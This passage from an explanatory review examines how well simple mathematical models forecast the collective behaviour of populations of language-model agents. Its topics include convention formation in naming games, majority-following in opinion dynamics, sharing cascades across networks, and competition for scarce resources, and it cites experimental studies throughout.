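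Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that every model they queried treated the game as having only two players. Repeating the first successful word forever works with two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words. Knowledge of the game also does not determine which letter should win, and it does not easily explain why a committed minority can overturn a settled convention.

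Such recall is part of the behaviour that a forecaster of AI agents is trying to predict. It would mislead the forecaster only if the real agents faced a less familiar problem than the one in the experiment.

### A response table for every possible memory

To study much larger groups, a team that included the same researchers replaced the agents in October 2025 with a table of measured responses, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two permitted words, a remembered interaction can take four forms, because each player can have chosen either word. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore be in

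$$1+4+16+64+256+1{,}024 = 1{,}365$$

different memory states. For each state, the researchers read the probability of each word directly from the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. The simulated agents then draw their words from this table.

Filling the table takes 1,365 queries at one query per state, whereas a single round of 10,000 two-agent meetings among 10,000 live agents would take 20,000. The researchers compared runs using the table with runs of live agents at several group sizes, for two word pairs with Microsoft's Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1. The share of runs ending on each word agreed closely between the two methods. In a separate check of 64 memory states, the table differed significantly from the model's sampled answers in four, about as many as would be expected by chance.

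The team made tables for Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using 11 word pairs with social connotations, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, each of which appeared with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

- **Amplified:** agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" leaned towards "Mexican" at first, and groups settled on it even more often.
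- **Created:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

An agent's first choice predicts these outcomes poorly because it depends on only one of the table's 1,365 entries, and each agent uses that entry only once. QwQ-32B had no clear initial preference in any of the word pairs, yet its groups ranged from nearly neutral to strongly biased. With "her" and "his", all four models had almost the same initial preference, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his". Testing one agent was enough to predict these group outcomes, provided the test covered every memory the agent might have.

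### Why larger groups were easier to predict

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with group size, from 0.626 in the smallest of four sizes to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. For each model and word pair that reached agreement, every run above a certain group size ended on the same word. That size was 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

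This happens because both chance and the agents' shared tendencies affect which word wins, and chance matters less as the group grows. When 24 neutral agents make their first choices, the share choosing one word typically differs from 50 percent by about 10 percentage points. That lead is often enough for a word to spread to everyone before any systematic preference takes effect. Among 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a percentage point. No word gets a decisive early lead by chance, so the slight bias in how the agents respond to their memories decides the outcome.

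Unlike the idealised majority-followers described earlier, the language models favour one of the two options, so chance does not decide which one wins in a large group.

The response table also contains everything needed for the mean-field equation for pairwise meetings. Suppose an agent in memory state $i$ chooses the first word with probability $q_i$, and its partner in state $j$ chooses it with probability $q_j$. Both choose the first word with probability $q_i q_j$, and both choose the second with probability $(1-q_i)(1-q_j)$. The two mismatches have probabilities $q_i(1-q_j)$ and $(1-q_i)q_j$. Each outcome leads to a definite new memory, so these probabilities determine the transition probabilities $P_s(i,j)$ without any fitting to group results.

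To find out which conventions a large population can settle on, the researchers calculated whether small deviations from full agreement would grow or shrink. For GPT-4o, deviations from both "White" and "African" shrink. A large population that starts with empty memories will end on "African", but one that has already settled on "White" should stay there. The final state of a GPT-4o population therefore depends on its history as well as its size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that a second convention can be stable even if no large population starting from the usual conditions can reach it. For Llama 3.1, deviations from "White" grow, so that convention should collapse.

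The equation also predicted failures to agree. For Llama 3.1 with the words "less" and "more", it predicted that small deviations from agreement on either word would grow, and large simulated populations did keep a changing mixture of the two.

This success depends partly on the simplicity of the game. If agents remembered ten interactions instead of five, the table would need 1.4 million entries. With the original ten letters and five interactions, it would need about 10 billion. Forecasting agents with long written memories therefore requires assuming that many memories have the same effect. When a complete table is feasible, other researchers can reuse it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same tables for agents that meet only their neighbours in a network.

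### Two numbers in place of a table

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (August 2026), De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues tried to summarise the response with two probabilities. Their game is closer to Steels's original. An ordinary program plays the speaker, and a language model decides whether the listener accepts the speaker's word. If the listener accepts, both agents delete their other words. The listener accepts a word already on its list with probability $p$ and a new word with probability $q$. In the original game, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.

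Suppose only two words are left. If $u$ is the lead of one over the other and $z$ is the share of agents that hold both, the mean-field equation for the lead is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{z}{2}\,(3p - 2q - 1)\,u$$

The lead grows if $3p - 2q - 1$ is positive, where $p$ is the probability that a listener accepts a familiar word and $q$ is the probability that it accepts a new one. If listeners never accept new words, the lead grows when they accept familiar ones more than a third of the time. If they accept half of the new words, they must accept more than two thirds of the familiar ones, because accepting a new word can make an agent discard the word that was about to win.

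The researchers ran groups of 50 to 150 agents on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The results for Mistral and Llama both fit the formula. For Mistral, $p$ was close to 1 and $q$ close to 0 at every temperature, and temperature barely changed how long agreement took. For Llama, a higher temperature lowered $p$ and raised $q$, and agreement took about four times as long at the highest setting as at the lowest.

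Phi-3 did not fit the prediction. At the lowest temperature, $p$ was about 0.75 and $q$ almost zero, so the expression was clearly positive, yet 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, $p$ was only 0.30, which makes the expression slightly negative, but the agents agreed anyway. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the slow runs to long word lists, because agents at the low temperature accumulated more than 30 words each and the equation covers only two. They suggest that the agents agreed at the high temperature because the groups were small, since the threshold is sharp only in very large populations.

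The test is also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers measured $p$ and $q$ during the same simulations they wanted to explain. They propose measuring the two probabilities beforehand with a few prompts, which would make the test more useful.

### When agents see everyone's opinion

In the naming game with a five-interaction memory, an agent's prompt does not get longer when the group grows from 24 to 10,000. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied agents whose prompts grow with the group. At each step, one random agent received a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the opinion each supported. It then chose which opinion to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, k and z, and the researchers swapped them at random to cancel out any preference for one letter. The agents had no memory, and every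 group started evenly split.

If $m$ is the average opinion, from −1 to +1, the probability of choosing the first opinion was approximately

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(bm) + 1]$$

This is the majority-following curve from the theory section in another form, so a majority can sustain itself only if $b$ is above 1. It fitted nine of the ten models tested, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. For some models, the curve also depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama 3 70B, for example, responded very differently to two of the five prompts.

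In groups of 50, agents using GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, $b$ fell as the group grew, so using a value measured on a list of 20 agents would overestimate agreement among 1,000. In networks, an agent's responses also depend on how many contacts it has.

Full agreement requires a much larger $b$ than a lasting majority does. When nearly everyone is on one side, an agent chooses the other side with a probability of about $e^{-2b}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2b}$ dissenters at any time. That number is below 1 only if

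$$b > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, a group reaches unanimity only through a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size. As the group grows, a model's $b$ falls and the threshold rises, and De Marzo and colleagues define the model's critical group size as the size at which the two are equal. They found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes, and that the best models' critical sizes exceeded the figure of about 200 often given for informal human groups.

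A group that fails this test can still be close to agreement. With $b$ = 2, all but about 20 of 1,000 agents would hold the same opinion at any moment. A forecaster who wants to know which opinion will prevail would hardly consider this a failure of coordination.

### Why the majority's pull weakens

In July 2026, Itkin measured $b$ again with the same prompt and six models, some of them much newer. Itkin asks when a majority can last, so the threshold is $b = 1$ for any group size.

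| Model | Critical size for full agreement (De Marzo and colleagues) | Critical size for a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | Not tested | No limit found |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | No limit found |
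| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | No limit found |

The two columns differ partly because they use different standards of agreement. DeepSeek's $b$ stayed near 1.9 at all group sizes, which is enough to keep about 97 percent of any large group on one side. The stricter standard is full agreement, which DeepSeek agents would stop reaching at about 45 members. Itkin warns that the method overestimates $b$ in small groups, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

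Itkin attributes the limit to the difficulty of reading a long list. The models followed a 75 percent majority at every list length, and only narrow majorities became harder to follow as the list grew. When Itkin added the number of agents holding each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's $b$ no longer fell with group size, and the limit disappeared. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities in long lists without these counts.

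De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They gave models a plain sequence of letters, 40 to 60 percent of which were the same letter, and asked which letter was more common. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, although it was far worse than GPT-4o at following a majority of "friends". They concluded that the social wording of the prompt caused the weakness.

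Itkin ran a similar check, asking GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and found no decline as the list got longer. Itkin takes this as support for the reading explanation, but it suggests that GPT-4o could read the list well enough when asked to. Both sets of results would make sense if the older models can count but often don't when the prompt asks what they want to support. Supplying the tally would then help because the models had skipped the counting.

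Under either explanation, a website that shows its agents "5,100 for, 4,900 against" may produce a lasting majority where one that lists 10,000 individual opinions would not.

The results for lopsided lists also limit what a single $b$ can describe. If an agent reliably follows a 75 percent majority but barely responds to a 51 percent majority, a single tanh curve does not describe its response. A group above its critical size might then stay divided if it starts evenly split, as these groups did, but reach agreement if it starts with three quarters on one side.

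Agents can still fail to agree when the choice is less simple than k or z. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, and had no stake in which number they chose. They did not reliably agree even when no agent tried to obstruct agreement, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were negotiations that stalled until time ran out, which a model of a yes-or-no choice cannot represent.

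## Experiments on opinions and sharing in networks

In most of the experiments on conventions and majorities, an agent could meet anyone or see everyone's opinion. Deployed agents more often hear from a limited set of contacts, so a forecaster has to decide whether to include data on which agents hear from which. How much this data helps depends on the question, and it differs between opinions, which an agent can revise in every round, and shared posts, which it cannot take back.

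### A model of magnets applied to opinions

The Ising model treats a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, while heat makes them flip at random. El and colleagues replaced the atoms with AI agents that favour one of two answers. The eight-round discussions described earlier come from this project, which covered about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini or on small versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

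Some groups discussed a competition mathematics problem with two possible answers. Each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, so their expertise differed. Other groups discussed a political statement, and each agent had the profile of a real person. Every tie was either friendly or unfriendly, and each agent received messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate inboxes. It then voted five times and wrote a short message with its majority answer and one reason. The inboxes held only the latest messages, and the agents had no other memory.

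Let $s_j$ be +1 if agent $j$ favours one answer and −1 if it favours the other. The probability that agent $i$ chooses +1 in the next round is

$$P(s_i=+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = g_i + (\beta_0+\beta^+)\sum_{\text{friendly}} s_j + (\beta_0-\beta^-)\sum_{\text{unfriendly}} s_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which a formula predicts from its persona and the question. The three couplings measure the pull of any contact ($\beta_0$), the extra pull of a friendly one ($\beta^+$) and the push of an unfriendly one ($\beta^-$). Suppose a friendly contact has a total weight of 1, an unfriendly one has a total weight of 0.3, and the agent leans slightly against, with $g_i = -0.5$. If two friendly contacts are in favour and an unfriendly one is against, $h_i$ is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the agent has a 77 percent chance of voting in favour. If every agent reacted to the group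 average instead of its own contacts, the rule would reduce to the majority-following curve from the theory section.

The textbook version has only one coupling, so an unfriendly contact repels an agent exactly as strongly as a friendly one attracts it. With language models, however, the fitted weight was between 0.99 and 3.03 for a friendly contact and between −0.47 and 0.73 for an unfriendly one. The unfriendly weight was positive in six of the eight combinations of language model and question type, so agents mostly moved towards the opinions even of contacts labelled unfriendly. This favours agreement over a lasting split into two camps.

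The fitted rule also explains why weak opinions hardened during the discussions. El and colleagues reran the rule with different amounts of randomness in the agents' choices. With a lot of randomness, the group average stayed near zero, and with very little it became fixed. The average fluctuated most at an intermediate level of randomness, which marks the transition between the two regimes. The randomness fitted to the real groups was below that level for all four language models and both kinds of question, so the rule predicts that an undecided group will come to favor one side.

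### What the network adds to a forecast

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next. If 90 percent do, a forecast that copies each agent's last opinion is right 90 percent of the time but never predicts a change. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They sorted the cases into four groups, by whether the agent changed its opinion and by which answer it ended up with, and averaged the accuracy over the four. Copying the last opinion scores 50 percent on this measure, because it is right only in the two groups where agents kept their opinion.

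| Forecast | One round ahead | Whole discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last known opinion | 50 | 53–65 |
| Own leaning only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| Own leaning and the group average | 54–74 | 55–68 |
| Own leaning and contacts, one coupling | 50–78 | 48–69 |
| Own leaning and contacts, three couplings | 75–86 | 61–77 |

The ranges cover all four language models, both kinds of question, and random networks both used and not used for fitting. None of the test questions were used for fitting. With three couplings, the rule beat the forecast based on the group average by 7 to 28 points one round ahead. Over a whole discussion, the lead was 20 points for GPT-4o mini on political statements, but practically zero for Gemma and Llama on mathematics when the network was new. Knowing an agent's contacts therefore helps a great deal in predicting its next vote, but that advantage sometimes disappears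 by eight rounds later.

For three of the four language models, the one-coupling rule predicted one round ahead less accurately than the forecast based on the group average, which ignores the network. The rule did worse because it included a strong push from unfriendly contacts when there was no such push.

El and colleagues forecast the mix of group outcomes by drawing each vote at random with the probability the rule predicted. The forecasts were off by three to five points on average and by about ten at most. Simulated agents changed their minds back and forth too often, but these errors mostly cancelled out in the group totals.

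The rule is compact, but it needs every agent's persona, starting opinion and contacts, and it updates the agents one by one. That makes it a measured-response model, with a formula in place of the language model, rather than an aggregate model. Even El and colleagues' mean-field forecast, which uses the group average, keeps each agent's own leaning. They did not test a model whose only variable is the group's average opinion, so their results do not show how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by leaving out the individuals. They also fitted the couplings to votes in live groups, so this approach requires running some groups before forecasting others.

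A later test suggests the rule is not limited to small or older language models. In groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4 Flash, it scored 80 to 82 when predicting one round ahead and 67 to 70 when predicting a whole discussion.

The rule ignores the content of the messages, which evidently matters. On mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced their friendly contacts more strongly than agents with the wrong one, and groups became more accurate as they talked. El and colleagues modeled this with a version of the rule that has separate couplings for correct and incorrect answers, but a forecaster who does not know the answer cannot use it. On political statements, groups running on three of the four language models drifted to the political right.

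### Why averaging predicts the pace but not the result

A much older model treats opinions as numbers that people average. In the version that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, agent $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to the opinion of agent $j$, its weights add up to 1, and its next opinion is

$$z_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,z_j(t)$$

In a connected network, this gives two forecasts. The group ends on a weighted average of its starting opinions, in which well-placed agents count for more. And the disagreement eventually shrinks by a factor $|\lambda_2|$ per round, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number close to 1 if opinions travel slowly through the network. The number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

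$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

This is 3.1 rounds if $\lambda_2$ is 0.8 and 13.5 if it is 0.95.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested both forecasts on groups of 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and another language model scored each message as for or against. The halving time closely followed the formula. When outcomes were sorted into for, neutral and against, the forecast of the final opinion was right 32 percent of the time, no better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Groups could turn against Bitcoin even if a large majority had started in favour of it, while they tended to end up in favour of veganism.

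The formula predicted the halving time well partly because the prompts specified how much weight an agent should give to its own previous opinion, usually 60 or 80 percent, and how much to its contacts' opinions. When Yazici and colleagues left out these percentages, about twice as much disagreement remained at the end. Agents without such instructions may not follow the formula as closely.

A small change to the averaging model explains how it can get the pace right and the result wrong. Suppose that in every round each agent also moves a little towards an opinion $z^*$ that the language model favours on this topic:

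$$z_i(t+1) = (1-w)\sum_j a_{ij}\,z_j(t) + w\,z^*$$

The group now ends at $z^*$ whatever the network and the starting opinions. Each round multiplies disagreement by $(1-w)|\lambda_2|$, which is close to the earlier factor of $|\lambda_2|$ if $w$ is small. With $w$ = 0.05 and $\lambda_2$ = 0.8, disagreement halves in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that an experiment could easily miss. But after 80 rounds the starting opinions retain less than 2 percent of their influence, because $0.95^{80}$ is 0.017.

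*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of such a pull. The researchers had groups of 30 agents post about climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted eight versions of the averaging model to the results. Adding a pull towards a common opinion cut the model's error on the group's average opinion by up to 88 percent. It helped in every combination of language model and topic except one, where the error was already small. Adding stubbornness about one's starting opinion or a preference for like-minded contacts, both popular in models of human opinion, made little difference.

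In each time step, the common opinion had a weight of 17 to 37 percent, while all of an agent's contacts together had 0.4 to 17 percent. For several combinations, a version without social influence predicted best. Probine and colleagues warn that the pull toward the common opinion may come from several sources, including the prompts and the program that scored the posts, and not necessarily from the language model's training. This matters for a forecast only if the prompts or the scoring will change.

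Averaging also keeps opinions within the range in which they started. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some families of language models, belief in the correct answer leaves that range. A pull towards an opinion outside the range would have this effect, and no choice of weights in DeGroot's model could reproduce it.

### Whether the network changes the final opinion

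*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) appears to contradict the studies in which the network was useful. Dhayalkar measured how single agents revise their confidence in a claim. The prompt contained a chat in which the language model had already stated its confidence, for example 35 percent, then gave another participant's estimate and asked for an updated figure. Dhayalkar repeated this for 49 pairs of estimates, four wordings and 45 claims, on eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. In 5 to 24 percent of the exchanges with a clear disagreement, the agent moved away from the other participant's estimate, which cannot happen if an agent averages the two estimates.

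Dhayalkar then put the measured responses into simulated populations of 10,000 agents, in which each agent heard from one random contact per round for 30 rounds. Across 27 networks, from disconnected to dense, connectivity explained none of the variation in the population's final average. The language model and the wording mattered much more. With four of the eight models, the populations came to believe common myths, such as that people use only 10 percent of their brains. With one small Qwen model, average confidence ended at 30 percent when the agents sounded certain and at 61 percent when they sounded hesitant, even though they gave the same numbers.

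The 10,000 agents were interpolated tables, but Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 live agents. The shape of the network changed the live agents' final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while the choice of language model changed it by up to 82 points.

These results are compatible with those of Yazici and colleagues. In classical averaging, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees, but Dhayalkar's analysis of connectivity covers only where the group ends up. If all agents have equal influence, averaging keeps the group's mean opinion constant on any network. If influence is unequal but the starting opinions are scattered at random over 10,000 agents, the mean still hardly moves. Connectivity would therefore have explained almost nothing about where the group ended up, even if the agents had averaged perfectly. The results for three of the eight models do contradict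 averaging. Their populations ended at nearly the same level whether average confidence began at 30 or 70 percent, as a common pull would predict.

The results of El and colleagues don't really conflict with this either, because their scores measure forecasts of particular agents. Contacts can determine which agents hold an opinion without affecting how many do. El and colleagues also report that different networks could lead to consistently different outcomes on the same question. But their groups had only 32 members and some unfriendly ties, so the position of a few agents could matter more than it would among 10,000.

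In Dhayalkar's large simulations, the network also could not affect an agent's response through the number of contacts the agent had, because each agent heard one contact at a time.

The structure of a network can change which convention a population adopts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* simulates the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which remember their last five meetings and choose words using tables of language model responses. In all 42 combinations of language model and word pair, the agents always agreed on a word, and in 40 of them the same word usually won on every network. The other two were word pairs with GPT-4o. When the words were "she" and "he", large well-mixed populations always settled on "she", but "he" won almost every run when each of 100,000 agents had four fixed contacts. This effect grew with population size,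 so chance cannot explain it.

The network had a larger effect on the speed of agreement. With QwQ-32B and only four contacts per agent, agreement took up to twelve times as long as in a well-mixed population. With 16 contacts, it took at most 1.8 times as long. But with Llama 3.1, agreement was sometimes faster in sparse networks.

The network could determine whether agents agreed at all. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when well mixed, but always did when every agent had four fixed contacts. When the researchers instead gave each agent four new random contacts before every meeting, the populations again failed to agree. A mean-field theory that uses only the number of contacts would therefore have predicted the wrong outcome. Lasting contacts let small neighbourhoods reach local agreements, which mixing constantly disrupts.

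The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention depends heavily on their positions in the network. On a network in which a few agents have far more contacts than the rest, the median share needed was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions. A security assessment that assumes a well-mixed population would miss this difference.

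### From one decision to a cascade

Sharing a post is simpler to model than holding an opinion, because an agent that has shared stays a sharer. In the experiment by Baumann and Starnini, a small share of the agents, $\rho_0$, start with the post. Each time another of an agent's contacts shares it, the agent gets a new chance to share. The researchers had measured $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares in a single decision after $m$ of its $k$ contacts have done so. By the time $m$ contacts have shared, the agent has had $m$ chances, so the probability that it has shared is

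$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\,[1 - f(j,k)]$$

Baumann and Starnini call this the effective response. If an agent's probabilities of sharing at its first three chances are 10, 30 and 50 percent, it declines all three with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, so the probability that it has shared by the third chance is 68.5 percent. A forecaster who used only the 50 percent figure would underestimate the spread.

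The next step is to find $q$, the probability that a randomly chosen contact ends up sharing. A contact either started with the post or picked it up from its own contacts, whose probability of sharing is also $q$. This makes the equation self-consistent:

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{\langle k\rangle}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of agents with $k$ contacts and $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts. The equation includes the factor $k\,p_k/\langle k\rangle$ because agents with many contacts are more likely to be somebody's contact. The inner sum gives the probability that enough of the contact's $k-1$ other contacts shared to persuade it. The forecaster starts with $q = 0$, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new $q$, and repeats this until $q$ stops changing. A similar sum over all $k$ contacts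 then gives the share of agents reached.

Suppose every agent has four contacts and eventually shares with a probability of 10 percent if one of them has shared, 90 percent if two have, and 100 percent if three or four have. The equation becomes

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\,[\,0.1\cdot 3q(1-q)^2 + 0.9\cdot 3q^2(1-q) + q^3\,]$$

If 8 percent of agents start with the post, $q$ settles at 0.23 and the post reaches 31 percent of a large population. If 9 percent start with it, $q$ rises to 1 and the post reaches everybody. The tipping point lies between these two starting shares, though each agent's behaviour is the same on both sides of it.

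Baumann and Starnini checked such forecasts against full simulations run on the small open model Mistral 7B. They used three kinds of network: a sparse random one, a denser random one, and a very uneven one in which most agents had three to five contacts but one had 155. The content of the post mattered as much as the network. On the denser random network, the starting share a post needed to reach half the agents ranged from 6 to 21 percent. The equation reproduced these differences closely.

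### Why the number of contacts matters

The language model's behavior did not match classic models of contagion, which assume that people respond either to the number of contacts who have done something or to the fraction. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 1 percent. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it, the same fraction, did so with a probability between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post.

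To test how much ignoring this affects forecasts, Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses of agents with different numbers of contacts into one curve that depends only on the fraction. On the very uneven network, forecasts of a post's reach were then wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. They were usually too high, because the single curve assumes that poorly connected agents are as easy to persuade as well-connected ones.

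Those figures come from a crude average that gives equal weight to every number of contacts found in the network, so the 11 percent of agents with ten or more contacts account for 94 percent of the curve. A sensible forecaster would weight the responses by how common each kind of agent is. Baumann and Starnini tried this and another weighting, and the error remained at least 3 percentage points for every post and network. The finding that the number of contacts matters is therefore better supported than the size of the error.

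Correcting the forecast afterwards does not work, because the direction of the error can change. For a post about the right to own a gun, an agent with three contacts had an 82 percent probability of sharing it after only one of them had, while the averaged curve gave 45 percent. On the sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the forecast was up to 50 percentage points too low and failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the population.

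Measuring one agent in a large group doesn't help either. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post spread widely from even the smallest starting share when they applied this response by the fraction of contacts sharing the post, but posts hardly spread when they applied it by the number. Majority-following strengths measured on long lists of opinions therefore apply only to agents that see such lists.

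The averaging error disappears if all agents have the same number of contacts. The researchers started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, then moved links step by step to make the numbers more unequal while keeping the average at seven. The error grew from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points. Someone who knows only the average number of contacts on a platform therefore cannot tell how large the error in such a forecast may be.

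The forecasts should succeed once they include the number of contacts, because these agents had no memory and the measurement covered everything they saw. The experiment therefore tests whether the forecaster has found all the relevant inputs. It doesn't show that agents with richer inputs are as predictable.

The formula for $F(m,k)$ treats successive decisions as independent, so it would not hold for agents with memory. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of sharing at each of three exposures. If it decides afresh each time, the probability that it eventually shares is 66 percent. If it remembers declining and never changes its answer, the probability stays at 30 percent. Telling the two agents apart would require measuring sequences of decisions rather than single ones. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such variables one at a time, first personas and then histories, until the forecast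 matches the full simulation.

### Agents that choose their own contacts

These forecasts all take the network as given, but agents that choose whom to consult also create it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tests a mean-field model of this process. Each network grows from four agents and contains two types, such as a stronger and a weaker language model. At each step, a program either adds an agent or puts existing agents in contact. One agent sends a message, and the recipient decides how much to communicate with the sender, measured in tokens, rounds and reasoning effort.

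Let $\theta$ be one type's share of all communication so far. Every step adds the same total amount, so on average the share changes by

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \frac{F(\theta_t) - \theta_t}{t+1}$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the share of new communication that goes to this type when its existing share is $\theta$. The share stops changing when $F(\theta) = \theta$. If $F(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.7\,\theta$, for example, it settles at two thirds. It gets there slowly, because each step adds less to the accumulated total, and about a quarter of the initial gap is still left after 100 steps. An early advantage can therefore last a long time even if it has no effect on the final state.

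Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated $F$ by fitting a formula to the language models' decisions about whom to communicate with. They then predicted 100 steps of growth and compared the forecast with the average of 50 simulated networks. The forecast was off by 10 percent on average for a mix of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and by 11 percent for two Gemini models. These errors are hard to judge without a simpler forecast for comparison, such as one that keeps $\theta$ constant. The test also used only the average network, so it does not show how well the equation would forecast a single one.

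The stronger language model usually became more influential, but prompts could reverse this. Agents told to explain answers gained more influence than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model. In those cases, a forecaster who knew only which models the agents ran on would have predicted the wrong hubs.

Part of the growth pattern comes from the experiment's rules. The program offers agents of the more prominent type as partners more often, so that type's prominence would increase to some extent whatever the language models decided. The rules also fix how often new agents arrive and how much communication each step adds. On a real platform, the forecaster would have to predict both.

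## Experiments on competition for scarce resources

In the experiments on conventions and opinions, agents gained from agreeing with each other or had nothing at stake. Agents that compete for server time, road space or profitable trades often do better by choosing differently from most of the others. A population of similar agents may do badly because its members tend to make the same choices.

### Why shared reasoning defeats itself

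The economist Brian Arthur described the standard example in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the bar is enjoyable only if at most 60 of them turn up. If they all use the same rule to predict attendance, the prediction will be wrong, because they will all go when it predicts a quiet evening and all stay home when it predicts a crowd.

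In the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that this is the bar problem with the capacity set at half the population.

Deciding at random works fairly well in such games. If each of the 100 people independently goes with probability 60 percent, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the bar is seldom more than ten people over its limit. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two people's decisions would raise the standard deviation to about 16, by the formula in the theory section.

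### Capacity and the sophistication of agents

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve *C* of them per round. The agents ran on old language models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model took the number of requests in recent rounds as input and gave a probability for each possible number in the next round. A program used these probabilities and *C* to set the agent's chance of making a request. In the more sophisticated populations, agents ran on different models, learned whether to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and sometimes formed groups.

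The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when the capacity *C* was 3 or less, but the most sophisticated populations did so least often when *C* was 4 or more. The crossover came where capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

This is weaker evidence about intelligence than it seems, because the simplest agents requested the resource at random with probability *C*/7. Random requests at that rate overload the resource in 32 percent of rounds at *C* = 2 and 36 percent at *C* = 5, so capacity hardly affects how often overload occurs. The grouped agents did not adjust their demand in this way, and only three or four of the seven made requests even when capacity was abundant. Demand near half the population would by itself put the crossover near one half, because it usually exceeds a small capacity and rarely exceeds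 a large one. At *C* = 1 the grouped agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds. Seven fair coins would do so in 94 percent, so a forecaster could have come close to the observed rate without any language model. The low overload at high capacity also meant that part of the resource went unused.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested larger models that reasoned about the game and knew the capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models from the same companies. Agents that decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31 percent of rounds.

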